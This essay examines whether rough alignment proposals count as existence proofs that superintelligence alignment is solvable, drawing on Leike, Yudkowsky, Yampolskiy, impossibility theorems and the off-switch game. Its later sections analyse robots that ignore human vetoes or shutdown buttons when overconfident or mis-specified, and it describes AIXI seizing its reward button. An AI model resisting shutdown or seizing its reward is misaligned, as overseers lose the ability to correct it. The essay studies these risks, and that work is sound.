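# Sketch solutions as existence proofs in AI alignment: how much should they reassure anyone?

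## What is a sketch solution, and what is it meant to show?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any human at almost every kind of task. No such system exists yet, so nobody can test a method for aligning one, and much of the argument over whether the problem has a solution depends on proposals that exist only as text.

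Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published one of these proposals on 27 September 2022. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* he described two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned. Researchers could stay perpetually ahead, always finding techniques good enough for the next generation of systems. Or they could find a lasting solution, a method that goes on working however capable the systems become. Leike sketched the lasting solution in four parts:

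1. A formal theory of alignment, exact enough that a computer program could check any statement about whether a given system is aligned.
2. A process for eliciting values, open to the whole of humanity. OpenAI was at the time paying people over the internet to rank its models' answers, which Leike thought barely better than the laziest available option.
3. Training techniques that make a system fully aligned.
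4. Formal verification, which here means a mathematical proof that the trained system meets the definition in the theory, given the values that people have expressed.

Leike acknowledged that he had nothing like the formal theory and wasn't sure how to approach it. The other parts depend on this theory, because without it there is no theorem to verify and "fully aligned" has no exact meaning for the people doing the training. He calculated that the theorem alone for OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, would fill at least 175 gigabytes and have to cover roughly 10^10000 possible inputs. The verification methods of 2022 handled small image classifiers. He wrote of the lasting solution (B) and the strategy of staying ahead (A) that "we currently don't know if B (or even A) is possible".

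Since the 2022 outline, Leike has moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 post, he was more optimistic than he had ever been, because fairly simple interventions had made the models of 2025 much better behaved. He still called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. His nearer goal is to build a model that is as good as human experts at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report some progress toward that goal in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the team chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and a benchmark for deception is far from a formal theory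 of alignment. The result helps the strategy of staying ahead but leaves the gaps in the 2022 outline largely unchanged.

A sketch solution is a rough proposal for solving a problem that leaves some steps unspecified or unproved. Leike presented his sketch only as a set of questions and requirements. Others use a sketch to answer the claim that nobody could ever control a mind far more capable than our own. They describe a rough scheme for doing it and conclude that the problem must be solvable in principle. This argument has the same form as an existence proof in mathematics, where a single example can settle whether something is possible.

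### Existence proofs

An existence proof is an argument that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, whether or not it gives a way to find one. The standard example concerns irrational numbers, which, like √2, cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power be rational?

Take √2^√2. Either it is rational or it isn't. If it is, there is the example, since √2 is irrational and appears as both base and exponent. If it isn't, then √2^√2 is itself an irrational number, and raising it to the power √2 gives

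(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2,

which is certainly rational. So an example exists either way.

The proof is short and correct, but a reader who follows every line still can't name the example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains, picking the right pair of numbers would require knowing whether √2^√2 is rational, which the proof doesn't settle. Mathematicians call such a proof nonconstructive. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that these proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

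A constructive proof produces the treasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives one for the same claim: raise √2 to the power log₂9, the exponent that turns 2 into 9. Since √2 is 2^(1/2), the result is the square root of 9, which is 3. The exponent is irrational, because if it equalled a fraction m/n then 2^m would equal 9^n, and an even number would equal an odd one. (√2^√2 turns out to be irrational, so the second branch of the earlier proof was the live one. Showing that takes a much harder theorem.)

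Constructive mathematicians must construct an object and prove that it has the property in question before they claim that it exists. A nonconstructive proof establishes that the object exists without constructing it. Sketch solutions such as Leike's are roughly the opposite, because they describe an object incompletely and don't prove that it would work. Calling a sketch an "existence proof" is therefore generous, and how generous depends on how much the description leaves out.

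An existence proof can refute the claim that something is impossible, because that claim covers every case and one counterexample disproves it. The proof doesn't show that most attempts will succeed, or that anyone will find a second example, or even the first if the proof is nonconstructive. For example, if we know that one of a six-digit lock's million combinations works, we know the lock can be opened, but a single random guess still has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.

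An existence proof also needs a genuine solution. A candidate that may or may not work doesn't refute the claim that a solution is impossible, though it may make that claim less plausible. It can immediately answer weaker complaints, however. If someone says that researchers can't even describe what a solution would consist of, Leike's four parts are a fair reply.

It also matters what counts as a solution. Leike's lasting solution had to work for every future system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, requires less. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control to AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and become able to use the agents' main useful abilities safely. The method need not work for more powerful successors or last forever; Carlsmith hopes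 the first safe superintelligence would help with both. His version of the problem could therefore be solvable even if an objection defeats Leike's plan, though a sketch that meets his standard might do nothing for somebody who wants a permanent guarantee.

### Birds and drawings

Before anyone built an aeroplane, birds were excellent evidence that a heavy machine could fly. A bird is a complete working example, with no steps left unspecified, so it has everything flight requires even if nobody watching it understands how it works.

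In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an argument from the late 1800s. An optimist points out that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, and expects winged machines to follow once engines are strong and light enough. A sceptic lists things nobody understood, such as how birds soar for miles without flapping, how they steer, and what all the feathers are for. The optimist was right. Powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and aeroplanes never needed to flap. Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce intricate designs even where a simple one would do, so the intricacy of a bird was poor evidence that flying machines would be hard to build. He is mainly interested in the human brain as a working example of intelligence, and he considers the story of flight only weak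 evidence about when machines will match it.

A natural example can show that something is possible and still leave much unknown about how to build it. In 1890, people could tell from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not which of the birds' features mattered or how long the engineering would take.

A drawing is weaker evidence than a working example. Leonardo da Vinci designed a flying machine some four centuries before the Wright brothers flew, and Kokotajlo remarks that it would not have worked even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. More power makes it easier to find some design that flies, but it doesn't fix a design that is wrong. Yet anyone who looked at Leonardo's drawing and concluded that human beings could one day fly by machine would have been right, even though his machine couldn't fly. Likewise, the failure of a particular alignment sketch doesn't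 show that the problem is insoluble, and even if the problem can be solved, it doesn't follow that any particular sketch would work.

The difference between the bird and the drawing comes down to a rule about evidence: evidence for a claim is strong to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false. A bird in the air would be astonishing in a world where nothing heavier than air could fly. A drawing of a flying machine would be no surprise there at all, since people can draw what they can't build. (Putting numbers on this takes some probability theory, which comes later.)

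Alignment does not yet have a working example that shows it is possible, as birds did for flight. The nearest thing is the behaviour of existing models, and researchers who think well of that behaviour tend to be careful about what they conclude from it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Leike is similarly cautious because researchers are still working "on easy mode", meaning they can read what a model produces and understand it. Once models act in ways their overseers can't follow, many current methods no longer work in the same way. Today's well-behaved models are examples of alignment in systems that people can still check, and the dispute is over whether alignment would last without that check.

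### Five levels of solvability

Two people who agree that a problem is "solvable" may mean different things, because the word can mean any of at least five claims, each stronger than the last. Suppose a safe holds medicine that somebody needs, and the owner has forgotten the combination.

1. *A solution is logically possible.* Some combination opens the safe.
2. *A solution is possible with unlimited resources.* Someone who could go on trying combinations forever would get it open.
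3. *A solution is affordable.* A locksmith can open the safe at a price the owner can pay.
4. *A solution is achievable in time.* The locksmith can finish while the patient is still alive.
5. *A solution is actually used.* The owner calls the locksmith, and the patient takes the medicine.

With a safe, the step from level 1 to level 2 is easy to overlook, because the door opens when the combination is right. AI systems give no comparable sign that they are aligned. Some possible program may well be both superintelligent and aligned, but even a search with unlimited computing power would need a test to recognise it. Leike's formal theory was supposed to provide that test. He suggested that, given an exact definition of success, researchers could in theory have a computer search the space of algorithms for training methods that make progress towards it. This is one reason why so much of his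 plan depends on the theory.

The distance between levels 2 and 4 can be enormous, as an example from mathematics shows. If there is a proof that an endless row of 0s and 1s can't be all 0s, then according to a rule known as Markov's principle, someone who checks the digits one at a time will eventually reach a 1. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is no guarantee that this will happen before the end of the universe. Many constructive mathematicians distrust the principle for this reason.

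Level 3 concerns what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra time and money it takes to make a system safe. They call a safe method competitive if it takes little more time and money than the unsafe method it replaces and performs nearly as well. Carlsmith asks only that the tax be low enough that nobody loses control, given the rivals who actually exist, even if a careful developer couldn't keep pace with the most reckless rival imaginable.

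Some parts of a plan are more urgent than others. In 2022, Leike already wanted a way of eliciting values that wouldn't take decades to set up, in case AI advanced quickly. By 2026, he was warning that AI systems had begun to automate AI research, which might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

Level 5 is partly political, and a sketch of a technical method may not address it. Leike wrote that a lasting solution would then have to go into use everywhere, and he put the phrase "all we need to do" in ironic quotation marks. Carlsmith's definition allows for a developer who solves the problem too late, when someone else's rogue system is already loose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 survey of researchers' views, reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent professor of AI, thinks safe and aligned AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to deliver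 it without regulation. Russell agrees with the optimists on level 1 and probably a good deal more, but he doubts that companies would do the work if nobody made them.

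## What does "solvable in principle" mean, and does anyone deny it?

People who say that alignment is solvable in principle tend to say it in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. Taken literally, this is a level 1 claim that in some possible world, an AI system far more capable than people does what they intend. Anyone who denies it has to hold that nobody could ever build such a system. But speakers often mean something stronger, such as that physics permits a solution, that an unlimited computer could find one, or that human scientists would get there if they had a few centuries and could recover from mistakes. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay on the technical obstacles, notes that intuitions vary on whether alignment is possible even in principle, and on what that would mean.

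The word "alignment" also has a range of meanings, and Leike and Carlsmith, for example, set different standards for it. Most people who say alignment can't be solved mean that no one can guarantee perfect behaviour forever.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that the field has skipped a step. Computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't in a class of unsolvable problems before trying to solve it. Yet as far as he could find, nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a highly capable AI in principle, let alone in practice.

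He then argues that they can't. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he wants it to be completely safe because he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human extinction is at stake. He thinks the most anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, since anyone can check its code, and leaves the cases in between for future work. A reader could therefore accept his conclusion and still expect people to build a superintelligence that has a 99% chance of never doing serious harm.

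The lack of a proof that alignment is solvable doesn't prove that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy himself quotes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research and now one of its most pessimistic researchers. Yudkowsky wrote that people ought to study a challenge in detail before they declare it impossible. He added that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematician has proved from stated axioms that something can't be done, or that the speaker doesn't see any way to do it. He admitted that whenever he had called something impossible, he had meant only that he couldn't see a way. Inventors spent centuries trying to build both flying machines and perpetual motion machines, and for much of that time nobody could have proved that only perpetual motion was impossible.

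How much someone needs to prove depends on what they want to do. A researcher seeking funding to look for an alignment method only needs it to be an open question whether one exists. A company that builds a superintelligence and trusts that a method will turn up is risking other people's lives, and "nobody has proved it impossible" is a poor reason to do that. Yampolskiy's complaint is much stronger against the company than against the researcher.

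A few critics do argue that control could not last, whatever resources the designers had. They picture an AI economy that maintains itself, with mines and factories constantly replacing its countless parts. They argue that no monitoring system could track every physical side effect of every part, since the monitors are parts too. Parts whose side effects happened to help them persist would spread, much as genes do. Chips and robots can do well in conditions that would kill people, so over the centuries the planet would drift towards those conditions, even if the system started out aligned.

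One reply is that an aligned superintelligence would foresee the drift and correct it. Critics answer that it couldn't foresee all of it. That is surely true, but a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. The critics need to show that some of the untracked effects would be lethal and would also escape correction until too late. Their worry is worth taking seriously, given how long people warmed the planet before most of them noticed, but it is far from a proof.

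### A lookup table that always does the right thing

Could someone supply the proof that Yampolskiy couldn't find? One attempt is nonconstructive, like the argument about √2^√2, and runs as follows.

1. There is a limit to how long a list of instructions people could follow, so there are only finitely many states of the world that they could deliberately bring about.
2. Rank those states from worst to best. Since the list is finite, at least one state comes top.
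3. Some group of people could reach the top state by responding in the right way to whatever they observed.
4. A table could list every series of observations that the group might make, with the group's response beside each one. A machine that looked up its responses in the table would act exactly as the group would, and would reach the same state.
5. A machine that achieves the best outcome within human reach is both aligned and superintelligent. So an aligned superintelligence is possible.

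The argument only requires that the table exist as a mathematical object. Nobody could ever write it down. If the observations came to only 1,000 bits, about as much as a short text message, the table would need 2^1000 rows, or roughly 10^301, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

The argument fails at step 5. Suppose the best achievable future is one in which people never build a superintelligence. A machine that followed the table would then help bring about that future, and calling it a superintelligence because the outcome was so good would assume the conclusion. The first four steps show that some computer programs lead to good outcomes. Superintelligences are computer programs too, but it doesn't follow that any of them lead to good outcomes, just as the existence of edible mushrooms doesn't show that some death caps are edible.

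A defender can instead define a superintelligence by its abilities, as a system that outperforms ten billion people at every task. Holding back is a task, so the system must be better than people at holding back when that is wise. Critics object that a system which shuts itself down, or never improves itself, has given up the abilities that made it superintelligent. But a system can have an ability and decline to use it, and the defender needs only one possible system that declines at the right moments. This informal argument is probably more convincing than the table.

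The table is also designed to reach an end state, whereas people want a world that stays good while its machines learn and perhaps redesign themselves. Defenders can partly fix this by ranking whole histories over some fixed period, since the table already matches each response to everything observed so far and can therefore steer through a history as well as towards an end point. But the table never changes itself, and some critics doubt that anything so rigid counts as superintelligent. A physical machine also takes time to compute and gives off heat, both of which affect the world it is meant to steer. Defenders say that a compact approximation to the table would do the job with little waste, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the five steps.

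In a related argument, machines replace people one at a time. The assumption is that every person could have a machine copy so accurate that no detector could tell the two apart by their behaviour, even a detector that used 10^35 arithmetic operations. If a president's copy took over and events went detectably differently, the rest of the world would itself be a detector, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to the next official, and so on until machines fill every human role. The world should then run just as it would have under people. To get something more capable than today's governments, one could instead copy the best possible team of up to ten billion people.

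This version deals with a continuing process, and a perfectly coordinated team of billions would outdo any single human at almost everything. But the copies have to be extraordinarily good, because small differences add up. If each swap could change the probability of a disaster by one in a million without being detected, eight billion swaps could change it by any amount.

These arguments still suggest that nothing about being a machine prevents a system from acting as well as a very large team of wise people would. Anyone who thinks that good judgement requires flesh and blood would need to answer them. They apply much less to the systems that worry alignment researchers most, whose plans no team of people could think of or follow.

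### What the impossibility theorems cover

Other writers start instead from theorems about what is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs' behaviour has a property, such as never doing harm, and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no program can correctly determine for every other program whether its behaviour has that property.

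No program can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so an inspector that could always tell whether a program will do harm could also solve Turing's problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) lists several related results, including one by Alfonseca and colleagues about containing a superintelligence.

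Rice's theorem covers inspectors that have to handle every program. A designer can instead choose one program, write it so that she can reason about it, and prove things about that program alone, as people routinely do with simple ones. Leike's plan called for a proof about a particular trained system, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* adds that, as a consequence of Kurt Gödel's work, in any formal framework rich enough to reason about such systems, some true statements about their safety have no proof. The designer would then have to find a system that is both safe and provably safe, which leaves her fewer systems to choose from but doesn't rule them all out.

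Rice's theorem applies to alignment only if level 1 is true. If no possible program were aligned, an inspector could answer "not aligned" every time and always be right. The theorem excludes that trivial case, so anyone who uses it to show that no general method can check for alignment has already granted that some possible programs are aligned.

Despite the title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes a similar concession in the text, where he says that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI. Part of his argument is computational. Rice's theorem strictly concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but Großmann cites results showing that even simple properties of ordinary neural networks can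 be very hard to verify in the worst case. He acknowledges that these worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

He also argues that there is no single, stable target to align a system to. People disagree, their values change, and AI systems may help to change them. Step 2 of the lookup-table argument assumes a ranking. Its defenders say that inconsistent human preferences aren't an alignment problem, but somebody still has to choose the ranking. Even a very low failure rate also adds up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 50 times a day if people use it 50 million times a day. Fifty rude answers are a nuisance, but one escape by a system that can copy itself could be a catastrophe. Großmann therefore has a good argument against relying on averages, though it doesn't show that no adequately safe system can exist.

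A theorem about the resources alignment requires fits the five levels better. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty, privacy and harmlessness. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and different beliefs about which situation they are in. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores are very likely to differ by no more than a small amount ε. To make agreement as easy as possible, Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and face no saboteurs.

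Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method of communicating requires at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. "On the order of" leaves out a constant, so the formula gives the rate of growth and not an actual bill. Ten times as many objectives means ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents means a hundred times as many. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the requirement. A faster computer doesn't help, because the agents are short of information about one another, and only messages can provide it.

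The requirement also grows with D, the number of possible situations, for a narrower class of methods in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first settle on common starting beliefs. D can be enormous, since fifty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish 2^50 situations, or about a quadrillion.

These limits apply to agents of any intelligence, as long as they have to agree by exchanging messages and the case is a bad one. They don't show that every case is bad. Nor do they show that agreement is out of reach, since Nayebi proves the reverse for the same model. The agents take turns to report their expected scores. As long as they disagree, somebody soon hears a report that lets them rule out some situations, and there are only finitely many to rule out. Once they share starting beliefs, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes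 them the rest of the way. The total is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ten agents, one objective, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term alone comes to a hundred billion messages, before any constant.

In Nayebi's model, a solution exists at level 2, and the barrier is at level 3. His advice, which follows from the formulas, is to settle on a short list of values instead of trying to encode all of them, and to concentrate oversight on situations where safety is at stake. He concludes that agents that can only sample a huge space of situations will miss some rare and harmful ones. Somewhere in that space, a system will be able to score well without doing what the score was supposed to reward.

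The model understates the difficulty of alignment in one respect. It defines agents as aligned when they agree about how good things are, but an AI could agree with people perfectly about that and still act on some other goal.

### Chess with an unlimited computer

Level 2 also has a more practical use. Some researchers first look for an unbounded solution, a procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, and then for one that could run on a real machine.

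Their favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring automaton that seemed to play chess. He argued, correctly, that a man was hidden inside, but also that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's could do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move dictates the next and the opponent may do anything. Poe thought the point could be proved mathematically.

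In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure for playing perfect chess. A machine would list every legal move, every reply to it, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play reached a win, a loss or a draw. The list is finite if a game counts as drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then work backwards, choosing at each position the move with the best guaranteed result for the player whose turn it was. Shannon estimated that there were about 10^120 possible lines of play, and that a machine checking a million a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He also suggested cruder methods, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas about which lines a program could safely ignore, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

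Advocates of unbounded analysis argue that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself, and that more hardware won't fix the confusion. Neither Poe nor Shannon could build a strong chess machine, but Shannon knew what one would have to do. On this view, alignment is still where chess was in Poe's day, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be both superintelligent and good for people if it ran on an impossibly large computer.

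Half of such a program exists on paper. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that pursues reward. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then calculates the total reward each possible plan would bring under each program, averages the results using the weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. After observing what happens, it repeats the calculation.

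No real computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact, so its flaws can be stated exactly too. Its reward is a signal from outside, such as a person pressing a button. AIXI maximises that signal rather than whatever the person hoped to encourage, so it would generally seize the button if it could. Hutter's definition also puts the agent outside the world it acts on, so AIXI has no proper way to represent the possibility of destroying itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head.

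In 2012, Paul Christiano, who later became a leading alignment researcher, tried to write down a better goal for an AI. His proposal was a formal version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for finding out what is good instead of stating it directly. The process starts with a great deal of data about one person's brain, which is used to pick out a mathematical model of that person, again favouring simple explanations. The modelled person is placed in a quiet virtual room with an unlimited computer and as much time as they want. They can think, run simulations and consult whomever they simulate. Eventually they write down a way of scoring outcomes, and that becomes the AI's goal. The AI could never run this process, but it could make sensible guesses about the result. For example, it could easily guess that the person would object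 to everyone's death.

Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution. The model might be a bad copy of the person, or the person might go mad in the room. Developers today train neural networks instead of writing an AI's goals as formulas, so they would still need a way to make a trained system pursue the goal Christiano defined. But his proposal does refute the claim that nobody could begin to state a tolerable goal precisely.

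Assuming unlimited computing power can also make a hard problem look easy by removing what made it hard. Suppose an AI is about to build a more capable successor and needs to know whether the successor will be safe. With an unlimited computer, it could simulate the successor exactly and see what happens. But to do that, the AI would have to be bigger than its successor, and the original problem was how a system could trust a successor more powerful than itself.

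A sketch solution can also leave out the hard part of a problem by naming it without explaining how to do it. A chess theorist before Shannon could have written a formula in which the machine always plays the move of greatest "ideal goodness". The formula would have looked rigorous until a programmer tried to write the code that calculates ideal goodness. Since nobody can run an unbounded program, mistakes like this can go unnoticed for a long time.

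Sometimes the extra power makes matters worse, because a goal that is safe for a weak optimiser to pursue may be disastrous for an unlimited one. A computer that uses a decent marking scheme to pick the best of 20 student essays will probably pick a good one. But if it searches every possible string of 5,000 characters for the highest mark, it will probably find something that exploits a flaw in the scheme.

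There is also good evidence that people can build things they are confused about. No one wrote down an exact procedure for recognising a cat, even for an unlimited computer, yet trained networks recognise cats very well. If the advocates of unbounded analysis thought the confusion had to be cleared up first, they were wrong. But the people who trained those networks had millions of labelled pictures and could see at once when a network got one wrong. With a superintelligence, that kind of check may not be available. The lack of an unbounded solution is therefore a stronger reason to doubt how far anyone could trust an alignment method than to doubt that someone might stumble on one that works.

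### What the pessimists concede

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a forecast he and Nate Soares defended in a 2025 book. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* is a long list of reasons why alignment is so difficult. Before the list, he writes: "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that work in practice.

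Yudkowsky suspects that alignment has simple solutions, but that when it matters people will still be using more complicated methods that work less well. He compares this to the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network needs a rule for turning its input into an output. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler rule works better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. The rule outputs zero if the input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged.

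In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that he would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Yampolskiy calls the problem unsolvable because nobody can reach complete safety, whereas Yudkowsky would be happy with much less but thinks people aren't on course to get even that. Both are pessimists, but a sketch that answered one of them might do nothing to answer the other.

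Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism concern the circumstances in which alignment has to be solved. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly and learning from it, but if the first really dangerous system is misaligned, he expects nobody to be left to learn. He also thinks there is a deadline, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that a careful developer can't escape this by building only a weak system, which might be safe but wouldn't stop a careless rival.

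All of this belongs to levels 3, 4 and 5. Yudkowsky already believes that alignment is possible in principle, so a sketch that shows only this would not change his mind. To do that, someone would have to persuade him that a developer would have the resources to use the method, get it right the first time and put it to use before somebody else built a system without it.

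## Which assumptions do sketch solutions hide?

How much a sketch shows depends on what its author left out. Some omissions are harmless, like the steps missing from a recipe with the line "make a white sauce", which any cook can supply. Others skip the only step that matters, as "ideal goodness" does in the imaginary chess formula. The two kinds can look much alike on the page.

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel called incomplete accounts of this kind *explanation sketches*. He thought a full explanation of an event lists the particular conditions and general laws from which the event follows. If a car radiator cracks on a cold night, the conditions include a radiator full of water and a tight lid, and the laws describe how pressure rises as water freezes. Historians rarely explain things so completely. Someone who says that farmers left the Dust Bowl because of drought and because California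 looked better relies on some general rule about when people migrate. Hempel doubted that anyone could state that rule accurately, but he accepted such sketches if they pointed to research that could fill them in.

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) applied a similar idea to biology. They call an account with gaps that nobody can yet fill a *mechanism sketch*, and they contrast it with a *schema*, a short description whose details biologists could supply on request. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema today, but the same words were a sketch in the early 1950s, when nobody knew how DNA could determine a protein. Craver later warned about "filler terms", verbs such as "process" and "encode" that name a step without explaining how it happens. Alignment proposals can contain filler terms too. "A supervisor module controls the AI" sounds like part of a mechanism, but "controls" may be the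 step that nobody knows how to carry out.

Imagining a solution can leave similar gaps. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, distinguished in 2002 between seeing no contradiction in a scenario and being able to imagine it in detail. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A student who sees no contradiction in the claim will probably see none in its denial either, yet one of them is impossible. She can imagine a newspaper announcing a counterexample, but the report could be wrong. To imagine the counterexample itself, she would need the specific number. Similarly, people who find an aligned superintelligence easy to conceive have usually imagined a polite, brilliant machine and a grateful public, but not what makes the machine behave that way.

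Peter van Inwagen (1998) doubted that anyone can judge remote possibilities. He compared judging what is possible to judging distances by eye, which works across a field but fails for the stars. People know that a table could have stood elsewhere in the room, but not whether iron could be transparent. Picturing a scientist with a clear lump labelled "iron" doesn't help, because the answer depends on how iron atoms behave. Whether a superintelligence could be aligned looks more like the question about iron than the one about the table. The same doubt also counts against certainty that alignment is impossible.

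### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the AI uncertain about its goal, a sketch simple enough to work through in full.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so both players receive the same payoff. The robot moves first and has three options:

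- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, a robot assistant, is wondering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth

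0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which is 8 more than booking at once. Her veto saves her from the 40% of cases in which the booking would have cost her 20 on average.

The example generalizes. Let G be the probability that the action is good for the human times its average benefit when it is good, and let L be the probability that it is bad times its average harm when it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L, and asking is worth G. Asking therefore beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of G and L. In the example, G is 18 and L is 8. Neither can be negative, so asking is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

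This holds even for a confident robot. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks.

### What the proof needs

The proof is correct, but it assumes that Alice says yes exactly when the hotel is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

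Neth shows how little human error it takes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she is lying or has misjudged what she wants. Asking is now worth G(1 − ε) − Lε, and it beats booking only if

ε < L / (G + L).

The limit is 8/26, or about 31%, when Rob is unsure about the hotel, but only 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, when Rob is 90% sure. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes, and at any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will stop asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original model of human error is typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of error.

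Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice if her "no" is probably a slip, so long as Rob's starting beliefs are sensible. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly. If the robot's obedience depends on its starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose starting beliefs leave out the truth. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the wider theory behind the game, a robot learns a person's goal by interacting with them.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead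 of the minus, and a robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The human's advice can change its mind about θ, but the risky action looks better than the safe one either way, so it ignores her. In 5% of games the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The result is never more than 2, so the human loses on average however well she plays.

A shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey's human makes mistakes less than 1% of the time, so the fault lies almost entirely in the robot's model. If the designers force the robot to obey the button, the human can get an average of 0.9, but the losses return if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

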